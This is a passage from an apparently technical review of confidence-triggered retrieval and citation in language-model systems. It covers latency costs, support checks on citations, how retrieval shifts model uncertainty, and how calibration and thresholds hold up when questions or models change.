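For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the trigger skipped 61% of searches. If the model read five passages for each remaining search, the average time would be 107 + 0.39 × 201 = 185 ms. That is 8% faster than reading five passages every time, but 40% slower than reading one, so a reported saving depends heavily on which fixed policy the trigger is compared with. With the pools, the trigger skipped only 19% of TriviaQA searches, too few to save time compared with either policy.

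In all three settings with a gain, the trigger skipped at least 60% of searches. The result for Natural Questions with the 32B model also depends on how the researchers scored the answers. At the same two-passage limit, without matching for time, the trigger's advantage was 3.5 points when an answer only had to contain the reference answer, but 0.6 points under exact match.

Dong and colleagues reported in the first version of the study, from June 2026, that at matched accuracy the trigger increased latency by about 27% with Qwen3-8B and reduced it by about 8% with Qwen3-32B. A larger model can skip more searches because it knows more answers. In the revised experiments on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the trigger skipped 86% of searches with the 32B model and 61% with the 8B model.

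These timings assume a fast local search, which takes 18 ms for one passage. A call to an external source takes longer. If the search in the third row took 500 ms instead of 18 ms, the time for a one-passage answer would rise from 132 to 614 ms, and the trigger would need to skip only 17% of searches to save time. With a 100 ms search, it would need to skip 50%. With the same model and questions, a trigger can therefore slow down a system that searches its own document index and speed up one that searches the web.

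TARG's 20-token draft adds little time to a long answer. With Llama on Natural Questions, an answer took about 10 seconds, and TARG added 0.012 seconds when it searched for 0.8% of questions. But Dong and colleagues limited answers to 24 tokens, and the draft would take nearly as long as an answer of that length.

A trigger saves time over always searching when searches are slow or when the model can skip most of them. Reducing the number of searches is easier than saving time, and it matters if each search costs money or the provider limits how many are allowed, even if the extra model calls make the system slower. A trigger can also improve accuracy, but only when searching would make many correct answers wrong. If searching rarely does harm and takes little time, always searching is simpler and at least as good.

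Designers can measure these quantities on a sample of their own questions, but a small sample may not show reliably which policy to choose. Dong and colleagues simulated pilots of 400 labelled questions, and in each one chose the fastest policy whose accuracy was within one point of the best fixed policy's. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, the chosen policy missed that accuracy target on the remaining questions in 56% of the pilots. A stricter rule that allowed for sampling error reduced this to 10%.

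Skipping a search saves less when a system must cite sources. Without a retrieved passage to cite, the system must either search for one after answering or give the answer without a source.

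## Confidence after retrieval, and whether a citation supports its claim

After a trigger flags a doubtful claim, the system has to find a passage that supports the claim before it can add a citation. It can't judge support by whether the model becomes more confident after reading a passage, because confidence also rises after the model reads irrelevant passages. The system therefore needs a separate support check, which compares the claim with the cited passage.

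### From a flagged claim to a citation

Suppose a model writes, "Old Trafford, the home of Manchester United, opened in 1909," and the low probability of "1909" triggers a check. A system could then take these steps (the scores are invented):

1. Isolate the claim. The system keeps only the doubtful part, as a statement that makes sense alone: "Old Trafford opened in 1909." If the sentence had started with "It", the system would first have to replace the pronoun with the name.
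2. Form a query. "When did Old Trafford open?" leaves out the doubtful date, for the same reason that FLARE masks low-probability tokens.
3. Choose a passage. The system cuts the search results into short passages and picks the closest in meaning to the claim. It describes the first match at the ground, on 19 February 1910.
4. Run the support check. A checking model reads the claim and the passage together and returns a score of 0.03 out of 1.
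5. Cite, revise or withdraw. The score is too low to cite the passage, so the system changes the claim to "Old Trafford opened in 1910" and checks it again. The new score is 0.97, and the system adds the citation. If no passage had given a date, the system could have deleted the claim or made it vaguer.

The second check in step 5 is worth the extra work because a rewrite can fail, as many did in the tests by Varshney and colleagues.

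*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a family of small models for step 4. Each takes one document and one claim and returns a score, and a score above 0.5 normally counts as support. However, a sentence can be mostly supported and still be wrong. In the paper's example, the claim is that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the source interview disagrees about labour but agrees about weather. The interview supports only three of the four facts in the sentence, so the sentence as a whole is unsupported.

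To teach this, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences read together, then made versions missing one of the two. The best model has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

MiniCheck counts a claim as supported if any one retrieved document passes its check, so retrieving more documents makes false support more likely. If each document had a 5% chance of wrongly passing and the errors were independent, five documents would give a 23% chance of a false pass. The rule also allows a citation when one document supports the claim and four contradict it.

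A support score doesn't distinguish a passage that contradicts the claim from one that never mentions it. The difference matters in step 5, since a contradiction calls for a revision, while a passage that never mentions the claim calls for another search. *SemanticCite* (2025) instead uses four verdicts (supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain), but its "unsupported" verdict also covers both cases.

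The published system closest to this path is Atomic+Search, from Vinod and Erk's *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026). It starts with a claim and one document. A language model splits the claim into facts of at most 25 words, and for each fact the system finds the most similar passage of about 420 characters. A MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters then scores the fact. The system labels facts scoring 0.80 or more as supported and those scoring 0.25 or less as refuted. For scores in between, it searches the web, mostly medical sites such as PubMed, and checks the fact again with the new text added. Another language model turns the results into a verdict.

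On 300 biomedical claims, Atomic+Search reached an F1 score of 66.7%. It scored 62.0% without the web search and 60.3% without splitting claims into facts. GPT-5 Mini with ordinary web search, a simpler system, scored 65.8%, less than a point below Atomic+Search.

The lower threshold is a weakness. The original MiniCheck models learned to give low scores both to claims that a document contradicts and to claims that it doesn't mention. If the larger model does the same, Atomic+Search will label some facts as refuted only because the first document doesn't mention them, and it won't search for more evidence on those facts, which need it most.

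### How confidence should change when a document arrives

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, describe how a model's uncertainty should change when it is given a document. They assume that the document is accurate and doesn't contradict itself. Their main example is the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?", where the right answer is Old Trafford and the wrong answer is Wembley Stadium.

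The table lists their five conditions. The last column shows how the average semantic entropy of Llama-2-7B-chat on PopQA changed. The first four rows use documents found with BM25, and the fifth uses documents chosen to be irrelevant.

| Answer without a document | Answer with it | The document | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | supports Old Trafford | fall | 3.78 → 3.21 |
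| Wembley | Wembley | contradicts Wembley | rise | 4.16 → 3.55 |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | supports Old Trafford | fall | 4.89 → 3.02 |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | contradicts Wembley | rise | 4.15 → 3.55 |
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | is about something else | stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

(These values exceed the maximum of 2.30 given earlier for ten samples because the study, like SUGAR, averages over the meaning groups without weighting them by size.)

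With documents retrieved by BM25, the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, fell by 0.58 when it kept a right answer and by 0.62 when it kept a wrong one. A fall of that size therefore gives almost no information about whether the document supports the answer.

However, Soudani and colleagues sorted these cases by comparing the answers with reference answers, not by reading the documents, so some BM25 documents in the "contradicts" rows may have contained nothing useful or the same wrong answer. When the researchers supplied a document they had chosen as relevant, the fall for wrong answers that the model kept was smaller (from 4.39 to 4.11) and not statistically significant, but it was still not a rise. Sorting the cases with a model that compared each answer with its document led to the same overall conclusion.

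### Irrelevant documents also raise confidence

On average over all PopQA questions, the content of the document matters little. The degree score in the table is one minus the average similarity between pairs of sampled answers, so it is 0 when the answers all match.

| Model and measure | No document | Irrelevant document | BM25 documents | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, semantic entropy | 4.86 | 4.37 | 3.45 | 3.19 |
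| Llama 2, degree score | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, semantic entropy | 5.66 | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.26 |
| Mistral 7B, degree score | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

An irrelevant document lowered both measures for both models without making the answers more accurate. Mistral's sampled answers were nearly identical when it was given an irrelevant document, and slightly more alike than when it was given the BM25 results. A system that treated agreement among answers as evidence that a document supported them would have rated the irrelevant documents very highly.

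Llama 2's semantic entropy fell from 4.86 to 4.37 overall, but it rose in the last row of the earlier table because that row includes only questions where the model kept its answer. Entropy must therefore have fallen sharply on the questions where the answer changed. On those questions, the irrelevant document seems to have moved the model to a different answer and made it more consistent about that answer. For a citation system, this is worse than a general rise in confidence, because the system would present the new answer with high confidence alongside an irrelevant document.

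One likely cause is copying. When a name or date is in the prompt, a model can reproduce it with high probability whether or not that name or date answers the question. Kook, So and colleagues (*Beyond Confidence*, 2026) call this copy inflation and measured it in agents that search over several turns. With the Tongyi-DeepResearch model, tokens that appeared in the retrieved documents had an average log probability 0.50 higher than tokens that did not, which makes their typical probability about 65% higher. Removing the documents from the prompt reduced the log probabilities of these tokens about twice as much as those of other tokens, which supports copying as the cause.

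Half of the agent's attempts copied at least 93% of their content words. Kook and colleagues gave the agent eight attempts at each question, and when all eight failed, average confidence was still 87% of its highest level. Confidence did tend to rank right attempts above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.837. Counting how many words in the answer also appeared in the best-matching document did better, at 0.908, and most of the benefit came from numbers and names. But word overlap can't show whether a document supports a claim, because "Old Trafford opened in 1910" and "Old Trafford closed in 1910" would overlap almost equally with the same passage.

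### Adding a support check to the confidence score

Soudani and colleagues also tried to correct the uncertainty scores. Their method multiplies the uncertainty after retrieval, $U$, by a factor that depends on how well the document supports the answer:

$$U_{\text{corrected}} = (1.20 - 0.05E - 0.05R_1 - 0.90R_2)\,U$$

$E$ is the similarity between the answers given with and without the document. $R_1$ measures how well the document supports the answer given without it, and $R_2$ measures how well it supports the answer given with it. All three lie between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the weights using 300 separate questions from each dataset.

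Two answers that stay the same after retrieval and start with an uncertainty of 3.5 can end up with very different corrected uncertainties, almost entirely because of the support check. With a support score of 0.95, the factor is about 0.25 and the corrected uncertainty is 0.87. With a support score of 0.10, the factor is about 1.06 and the corrected uncertainty is 3.69.

With MiniCheck as the support check, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 2 rose from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA, and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. A general-purpose entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, gave smaller gains, reaching 0.698 on Natural Questions. The main results compare only corrected and uncorrected uncertainty, so they don't show how well MiniCheck's score does alone, which would be useful to know because $R_2$ has such a large weight.

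The correction did not help with wrong answers that stay the same when evidence contradicts them. On Natural Questions, uncertainty rose as it should for 34% of these answers before the correction and 33% after it. When the answer stays the same, $E$ is 1, so the formula can multiply uncertainty by at most 1.15. On PopQA, the average entropy for this group fell from 4.16 to 3.55, and multiplying 3.55 by 1.15 gives 4.08, which is still below 4.16. The correction improved the ranking mainly by lowering the uncertainty of supported answers, and did little to raise it for the others.

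### Newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and neither model in the study is close to current ones, but later experiments found similar problems with other confidence signals. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to state their confidence after reading three retrieved passages. Each model's calibration error, averaged over four datasets, was above 0.4 with each of two search methods.

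Liu and colleagues then gave two of the models a passage containing the answer, along with two more passages. When the added passages were irrelevant, the models stated higher confidence, and AUROC fell by 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.7% for a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same despite the conflict between sources, and calibration error rose by roughly a third.

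Training can make confidence respond better to evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, on questions that need three supporting paragraphs. They showed each model the same question with no paragraphs, with only distracting ones, and with one, two or all three of the supporting ones. For each version, they sampled several answers and recorded the share that were right. They then trained the model to predict this share before answering. Its prediction was the probability it gave to "answer now" over "seek more information".

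For Qwen3.8-27B, training lowered the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.092 and raised AUROC from 0.738 to 0.830. Changes in the evidence shifted both confidence and accuracy, and training raised the correlation between those shifts from 0.27 to 0.72. The gains for Kimi K2.6 were smaller, with AUROC rising from 0.750 to 0.787.

Another approach varies the search. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, point out that resampling the answer does not account for the chance that the search engine returned the wrong documents. Their method goes back to a random step in the model's work and either rephrases the search query, tells the model to treat the earlier results as unhelpful, or has it check its final answer. Confidence is the share of these altered runs that reach the original answer. The method raised AUROC by more than 5% on average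 over earlier methods and needed about three runs instead of ten.

Both methods predict whether the answer is right, not whether a passage supports it, so even perfectly calibrated confidence can't replace a check that the citation supports the claim. For example, a model that can name Manchester United's stadium without retrieval will still answer correctly when it is given only distracting paragraphs. Li and colleagues count such evidence as sufficient because the model answers correctly with it, and high confidence would be well calibrated. But none of those paragraphs could be cited to support the answer.

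### Citations to passages the model did not use

A passage can also support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that gives the false date has used the passages, and one that still gives the original date has answered from memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. The rate depends on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 8.2% when they moved dates by 18 to 40 years and 4.6% when they moved them by 2 to 5 years.

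The four largest models gave citations for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. The citations for claims from memory were wrong because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage. A support check should have caught them, but an entailment model did little better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-7B, it separated the two kinds of claim with an AUROC of 0.532 when it read only the cited passage. Three other entailment models did no better when the check used the best match among all the passages.

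Abbas and colleagues attribute the failure to a model answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with its answer. This can't be the reason in their test, because no passage contained the original date. More likely, the checker gave too little weight to one changed date in a passage that otherwise matched. The estimate is rough because Qwen2.5-7B produced only 35 claims from memory, but the result is a good reason to test any support check on altered dates and numbers before relying on it.

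Models can also choose citations for superficial reasons. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

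This happened for 14.0% of the claims on Natural Questions and 14.8% on another set based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on questions with web documents. Other groups had used reinforcement learning that rewards right answers to build three search agents from the same model, and these did no better. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) offers an explanation based on the internals of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the decision to add a citation relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

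How much this matters depends on what the citation is for. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage the model did not use cannot confirm the claim. That seems too strong, because a reliable page that gives the opening date of Old Trafford confirms the date wherever the model learned it. When a system adds citations after the model has written its answer, the model never used the cited passages. Such citations can still mislead if the system searches until it finds a passage that agrees and ignores the ones that do not. A support check that also reports contradictions would reduce this risk.

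### Citing only doubtful claims or every factual claim

Citing sources only for doubtful claims saves many searches and support checks. *MiniCheck* cites an earlier set of generated biographies, each 110 to 150 words long and containing 26 to 41 facts. Checking every fact in one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 support checks. If a trigger flagged a quarter of the facts, the system would need about 33 to 51 checks and a quarter of the searches.

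The disadvantage is that confident errors get neither a check nor a source. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, 8 of them wrong, and the trigger flags 10 claims, including 5 of the wrong ones. The system searches 10 times instead of 40, but 3 errors remain among the 30 claims without citations. Searching for all 40 gives the system a chance to find every error, though it may still miss some because searches fail and support checks make mistakes.

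In some fields, a trigger would miss far more than three errors in eight. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested models on Saudi data protection law and the European Union's GDPR. The models stated an average confidence of 0.91 in the citations they made up. A system that checked only citations with a confidence below 0.8 would have missed 91.1% of these fabrications. Average confidence was 0.95 for correct responses and 0.84 for incorrect ones, too close for any threshold to work well. Agreement has a similar limit. In a test on biomedical claims, *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found that models could agree on whether a claim was true and still write evidence that was incomplete or not based on the source.

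Selective citation can also confuse readers. A claim might have no citation because the model's confidence was high, or because the system searched and found nothing. Readers can't tell which unless the system marks the difference. They may also assume that the cited claims are the important ones, when those are the claims for which the model's confidence was lowest.

Few systems from 2025 or 2026 use the writing model's confidence in a claim to decide whether to cite a source for it. Atomic+Search is similar, but it decides when to search based on the checker's uncertainty about the evidence. Other recent systems use confidence in each claim to edit the answer. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) removes low-confidence claims and rebuilds the answer from the rest, which improved accuracy. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) includes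 a method that gives the model each claim with its confidence score and asks it to remove or generalise uncertain details. Neither method needs a search, but readers get no sources to check, and errors made with high confidence remain in the answer.

Research on where citations belong mostly focuses on the type of sentence rather than the model's confidence. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) lists deciding whether a sentence needs a citation as a separate task in adding citations to finished text. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared the choices of models and people on 5,192 Wikipedia sentences and found that they agreed only a little over 60% of the time. Models chose sentences containing numbers and people's names less often than people did.

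A reasonable compromise is to cite every claim that contains a number, date or name, or that concerns health or law, and use the confidence trigger for the rest. This requires more searches than the trigger alone, but a confident error about a drug dose would at least lead to a search and a check that the source supports the claim.

### How confidence labels and sources affect readers

Some systems show readers the confidence score itself. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such displays with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer appeared with no indicator, a high or low confidence label or percentage, icons showing sources, or source icons and a sentence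 such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and rated the chatbot again.

The indicators had small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the marking affected their ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The effect of the marking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a high-confidence label probably made wrong answers more believable.

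Source icons alone had the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79, but the differences between indicator types were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants trusted answers with a confidence label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage. Once they learned whether the answer was right, indicator type no longer had a significant effect on trust, but correctness had a very large one. Trust fell further after a wrong answer marked as high confidence than after one marked as low confidence.

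Interviews with eight other users suggest one reason confidence labels are risky. Some took "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One user thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. But with a confidence trigger, the high-confidence claims are the ones the system did not check.

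In a separate survey of 1,000 users, reading the chatbot's sources was among the most common ways to verify an answer, and asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common. But the experiment did not test whether reading sources helps, because participants could not open a source or see which claim it supported. The icons were part of a static image and applied to the whole answer. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who did check the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, although they still accepted some wrong answers.

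## A threshold set on one kind of question and used on another

A designer sets a trigger's threshold on questions with known answers, but users may ask questions of a different kind. The trigger can then let through many more errors than the designer intended, or start many more searches. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues measured how far thresholds miss their targets under this kind of distribution shift in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025).

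### Nineteen scores tested on trivia

Bakman and colleagues computed 19 uncertainty scores for answers from Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Three of the scores need access to a model's internals, so they were computed only for Llama. For each score, they set thresholds on 500 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real search-engine queries) or GSM8K (school mathematics). They then tested every threshold on 1,000 trivia questions.

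Each threshold had a target recall, which is the share of wrong answers it should flag. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of the errors on the questions used to set it, but only 65% on the test questions. The error at that target is 0.15. Average recall error (ARE) repeats the comparison for every target from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and takes the mean:

$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^* \in \mathcal{R}} |r^* - r|$$

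Here $r^*$ is the target, $r$ is the recall on the test questions, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of targets. The table shows eight of the scores, ordered by how well thresholds set on mathematics questions worked for Llama. MARS is an average log-probability that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the answer. LARS is a small neural network trained on labelled answers to turn token probabilities into a score.

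| Score | Llama, set on trivia | Llama, search queries | Llama, mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, set on trivia | GPT-4o-mini, search queries | GPT-4o-mini, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Average log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
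| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Attention score | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 | | | |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

With Llama, setting the threshold on mathematics instead of trivia raised the error of average log-probability from 0.030 to 0.103 and that of semantic entropy from 0.035 to 0.073. The error of P(True), the model's own true-or-false judgement, rose from 0.035 to 0.255, so its thresholds missed their targets by about 25 percentage points on average. The attention score did equally well with thresholds set on trivia and on search queries, but failed badly with thresholds set on mathematics. Good results after a small change in question type are therefore weak evidence that a score will work after a large one.

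Verbalized confidence missed its target by 0.172 with Llama even when the threshold came from other trivia questions. This may be because models tend to state a few round numbers. If half of all wrong answers come with a stated confidence of 90%, a threshold flags either all of that half or none of it, so no setting can catch the share the designer wants.

On GPT-4o-mini, several scores did slightly better with thresholds from the other datasets than with those from trivia. These differences may be noise. A recall threshold depends only on the wrong answers, and 500 questions might include about 100 of them, which gives a standard error of 4 points at a target of 80%. Noise of that size does not explain the larger failures of LARS and P(True).

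Average recall error also doesn't show how many right answers the threshold flags, because it is calculated only from wrong answers. A threshold that meets its recall target exactly could still start twice as many searches as the designer planned. Under this measure, catching too many errors is also no better than catching too few.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a threshold is a fixed value. Suppose five wrong trivia answers have uncertainties of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and three right ones have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A trigger that searches at 0.5 or above catches four of the five errors. If every uncertainty is 0.1 lower on a new kind of question, the wrong answers still rank above the right ones, so the AUROC is still 1, but the trigger catches only three errors. If every uncertainty is 0.2 higher, it catches all five but also runs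 a search for one answer that was already right.

A threshold set on mathematics would probably also flag many correct trivia answers as uncertain. A mathematical solution contains many easily predicted tokens, so even a wrong solution can have a high average log-probability. To catch 80% of wrong solutions, a designer has to set the uncertainty threshold low. Short trivia answers contain fewer predictable tokens, so many of them would exceed that threshold even when they are right.

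Scores based on agreement between samples don't depend on answer length in this way, which may be why semantic entropy and eccentricity still worked fairly well. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the degree score also compares sampled answers, and it went from 0.041 to 0.169 with Llama.

### Changes in wording, difficulty and date

A shift can occur within the same subject. Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors and earlier chat messages had little effect on how well most of the scores ranked answers, but the values of the scores can change even when the ranking doesn't. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured calibration directly on Laya, a model that makes decisions instead of answering open questions. Putting the input in capital letters cut accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction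 fitted on the normal text reduced the error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. The correction fitted on normal text therefore achieved 63% of the improvement gained by fitting on capitalised text. For a fine-tuned model in the same test, it achieved only 38%.

Harder questions lower accuracy, but they don't always change which answers deserve more confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, argues that many shifts in the questions models face in use follow this pattern. Its correction converts each confidence $p$ to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and adds the same constant to all of them. Adding −1, for example, turns confidences of 0.90 and 0.60 into about 0.77 and 0.36. The order stays the same, so the correction has the same effect as moving the threshold. It can't help when the order itself is unreliable,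 as it was on specialist medical questions.

Changes over time are harder to detect from confidence. A model trained before an election may give the previous prime minister's name with high probability and repeat it in every sample, just as it did when that answer was right. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists outdated knowledge among the shifts left for future work. Until there is better evidence, it seems safer to search for anything that may have changed recently, whatever the model's confidence.

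### How post-training changes confidence

The model can also change while the questions stay the same. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, produce answers people prefer or solve problems. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is an early source on how post-training affects calibration. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment* (2026) cites that report as part of the evidence that post-training often makes models more overconfident.

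*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why pretrained models are calibrated. Pretraining penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the correct text. In a simplified case with two possible answers, a model might give its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 but be right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty would be −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to 0.673. If the model can easily learn this adjustment, pretraining should already have made it.

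To make the adjustment, the model has to predict its answer before it starts writing. This is feasible for a short factual answer but much harder when the model has to work through a problem first, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for pretrained models that answer directly, but not for models that reason step by step or have had post-training.

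Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, measuring confidence as the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated on four datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. The instruction-tuned versions were not reliably calibrated in any answer style. The researchers fully proved only one of the three steps in their theory, but its predictions matched the results.

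Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. Accuracy on similar problems rose from 75.1% to 83.3%, but the calibration error of its stated confidence also rose, from 0.137 to 0.162. On TriviaQA, which was not part of the training, accuracy improved too, but calibration error rose from 0.298 to 0.418 and AUROC fell from 0.597 to 0.509. After training, the model's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding which trivia answers to check, even with a new threshold.

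Fine-tuning for a task can have a similar effect. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions and found that calibration was best early in training. After that, accuracy improved only slightly while calibration error rose. A designer who fine-tunes a model and picks the most accurate version may therefore need a new threshold, even if the questions haven't changed.

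### Using the pretrained model to correct confidence

If pretraining produces better calibration, the pretrained version of a model could help correct the post-trained one. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. If two candidate answers have logits that differ by 3, the more likely one has a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.82 with *T* = 2.

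Designers normally choose *T* using labelled answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) instead chooses the value that brings the post-trained model's confidence closest to the pretrained model's. It uses only questions that both models answer the same way, because when they disagree, the pretrained model's confidence tends to be lower than the post-trained model's accuracy, and matching it would produce underconfidence. The method reduced average calibration error by up to 15.08%. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also takes confidence from the pretrained model. Its calibration error across five datasets and three model families was on average 42.90% lower than that of the best label-free alternatives.

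These methods may not carry over to models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) found that confidence taken from a pretrained model was poorly calibrated in tests on reasoning models. That fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which doesn't predict good calibration for pretrained models that reason step by step. Many companies also don't offer access to the pretrained versions of their models.

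### What recalibration can do for a threshold

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling (which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled answers) and isotonic regression convert a raw score into a better estimate of accuracy. But Dong and colleagues found that recalibrating scores without changing their order doesn't affect the decisions made with a tuned threshold. Changing which answers trigger a search requires information about the new questions or a score that ranks answers differently.

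Recalibration matters more for a system that weighs the chance of error against the resources a search would use, which requires a realistic probability. But the correction depends on the data used to fit it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tested a Mistral-7B model, trained on human preferences between answers, on questions unlike those used for calibration. Temperature scaling removed only part of the model's overconfidence, and its most confident answers were still right less often than their scores implied.

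The choice of score also affects how well a correction transfers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt scaling on each of three datasets and applied each fit to all three. Corrections for semantic uncertainty transferred best, which is consistent with the low recall errors of semantic entropy in the tests by Bakman and colleagues. Occasionally, a correction from another dataset worked better than one from the same dataset. This happened when the model was overconfident on both datasets, or underconfident on both, but the error on one was too slight to give a clear pattern to fit. If the model were overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on the other, the borrowed correction would do harm.

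Rank-preserving calibration adjusts confidence values but keeps their order. According to *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), it assumes that this order remains informative when the kind of question changes. It is therefore suited to questions that are uniformly harder, but not to those on which the model's confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones.

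### Conformal methods and their guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a designer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and wants a 90% chance of keeping the right option on a new question. For each of the 99, the program computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, then sorts the results and takes the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.85, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15 on each new question. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the program keeps the first two. A retrieval system could search when the program keeps more than one option.

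The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but the new questions must come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. Lin and colleagues broke this condition by setting thresholds on one of 17 subjects and testing them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models. For every model, some pairs fell well below the 90% target, and for several models more than half of the pairs missed it.

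To reduce these failures, they gave more weight to old questions that resembled the new ones. A classifier was trained to distinguish old questions from new ones using a numerical representation of each question's meaning. If the two groups are equally large, an old question that the classifier gives an 80% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, while one with a 20% chance gets 0.25. The method improved median coverage for all 16 models, with the largest gains where the standard method had failed most severely. It also kept more options per question, which would mean more searches in a retrieval system.

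Reweighting needs no labels for the new questions, but it can leave little usable data. If 10 of 100 old questions have a weight of 4 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.25, all 100 provide only about as much information as 24 equally weighted questions. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), reweighting also requires that the old questions cover the full range of the new ones and that comparable questions have the same chance of a right answer in both groups. If a model knows less about recent court cases than older ones, giving more weight to legal questions won't correct for that.

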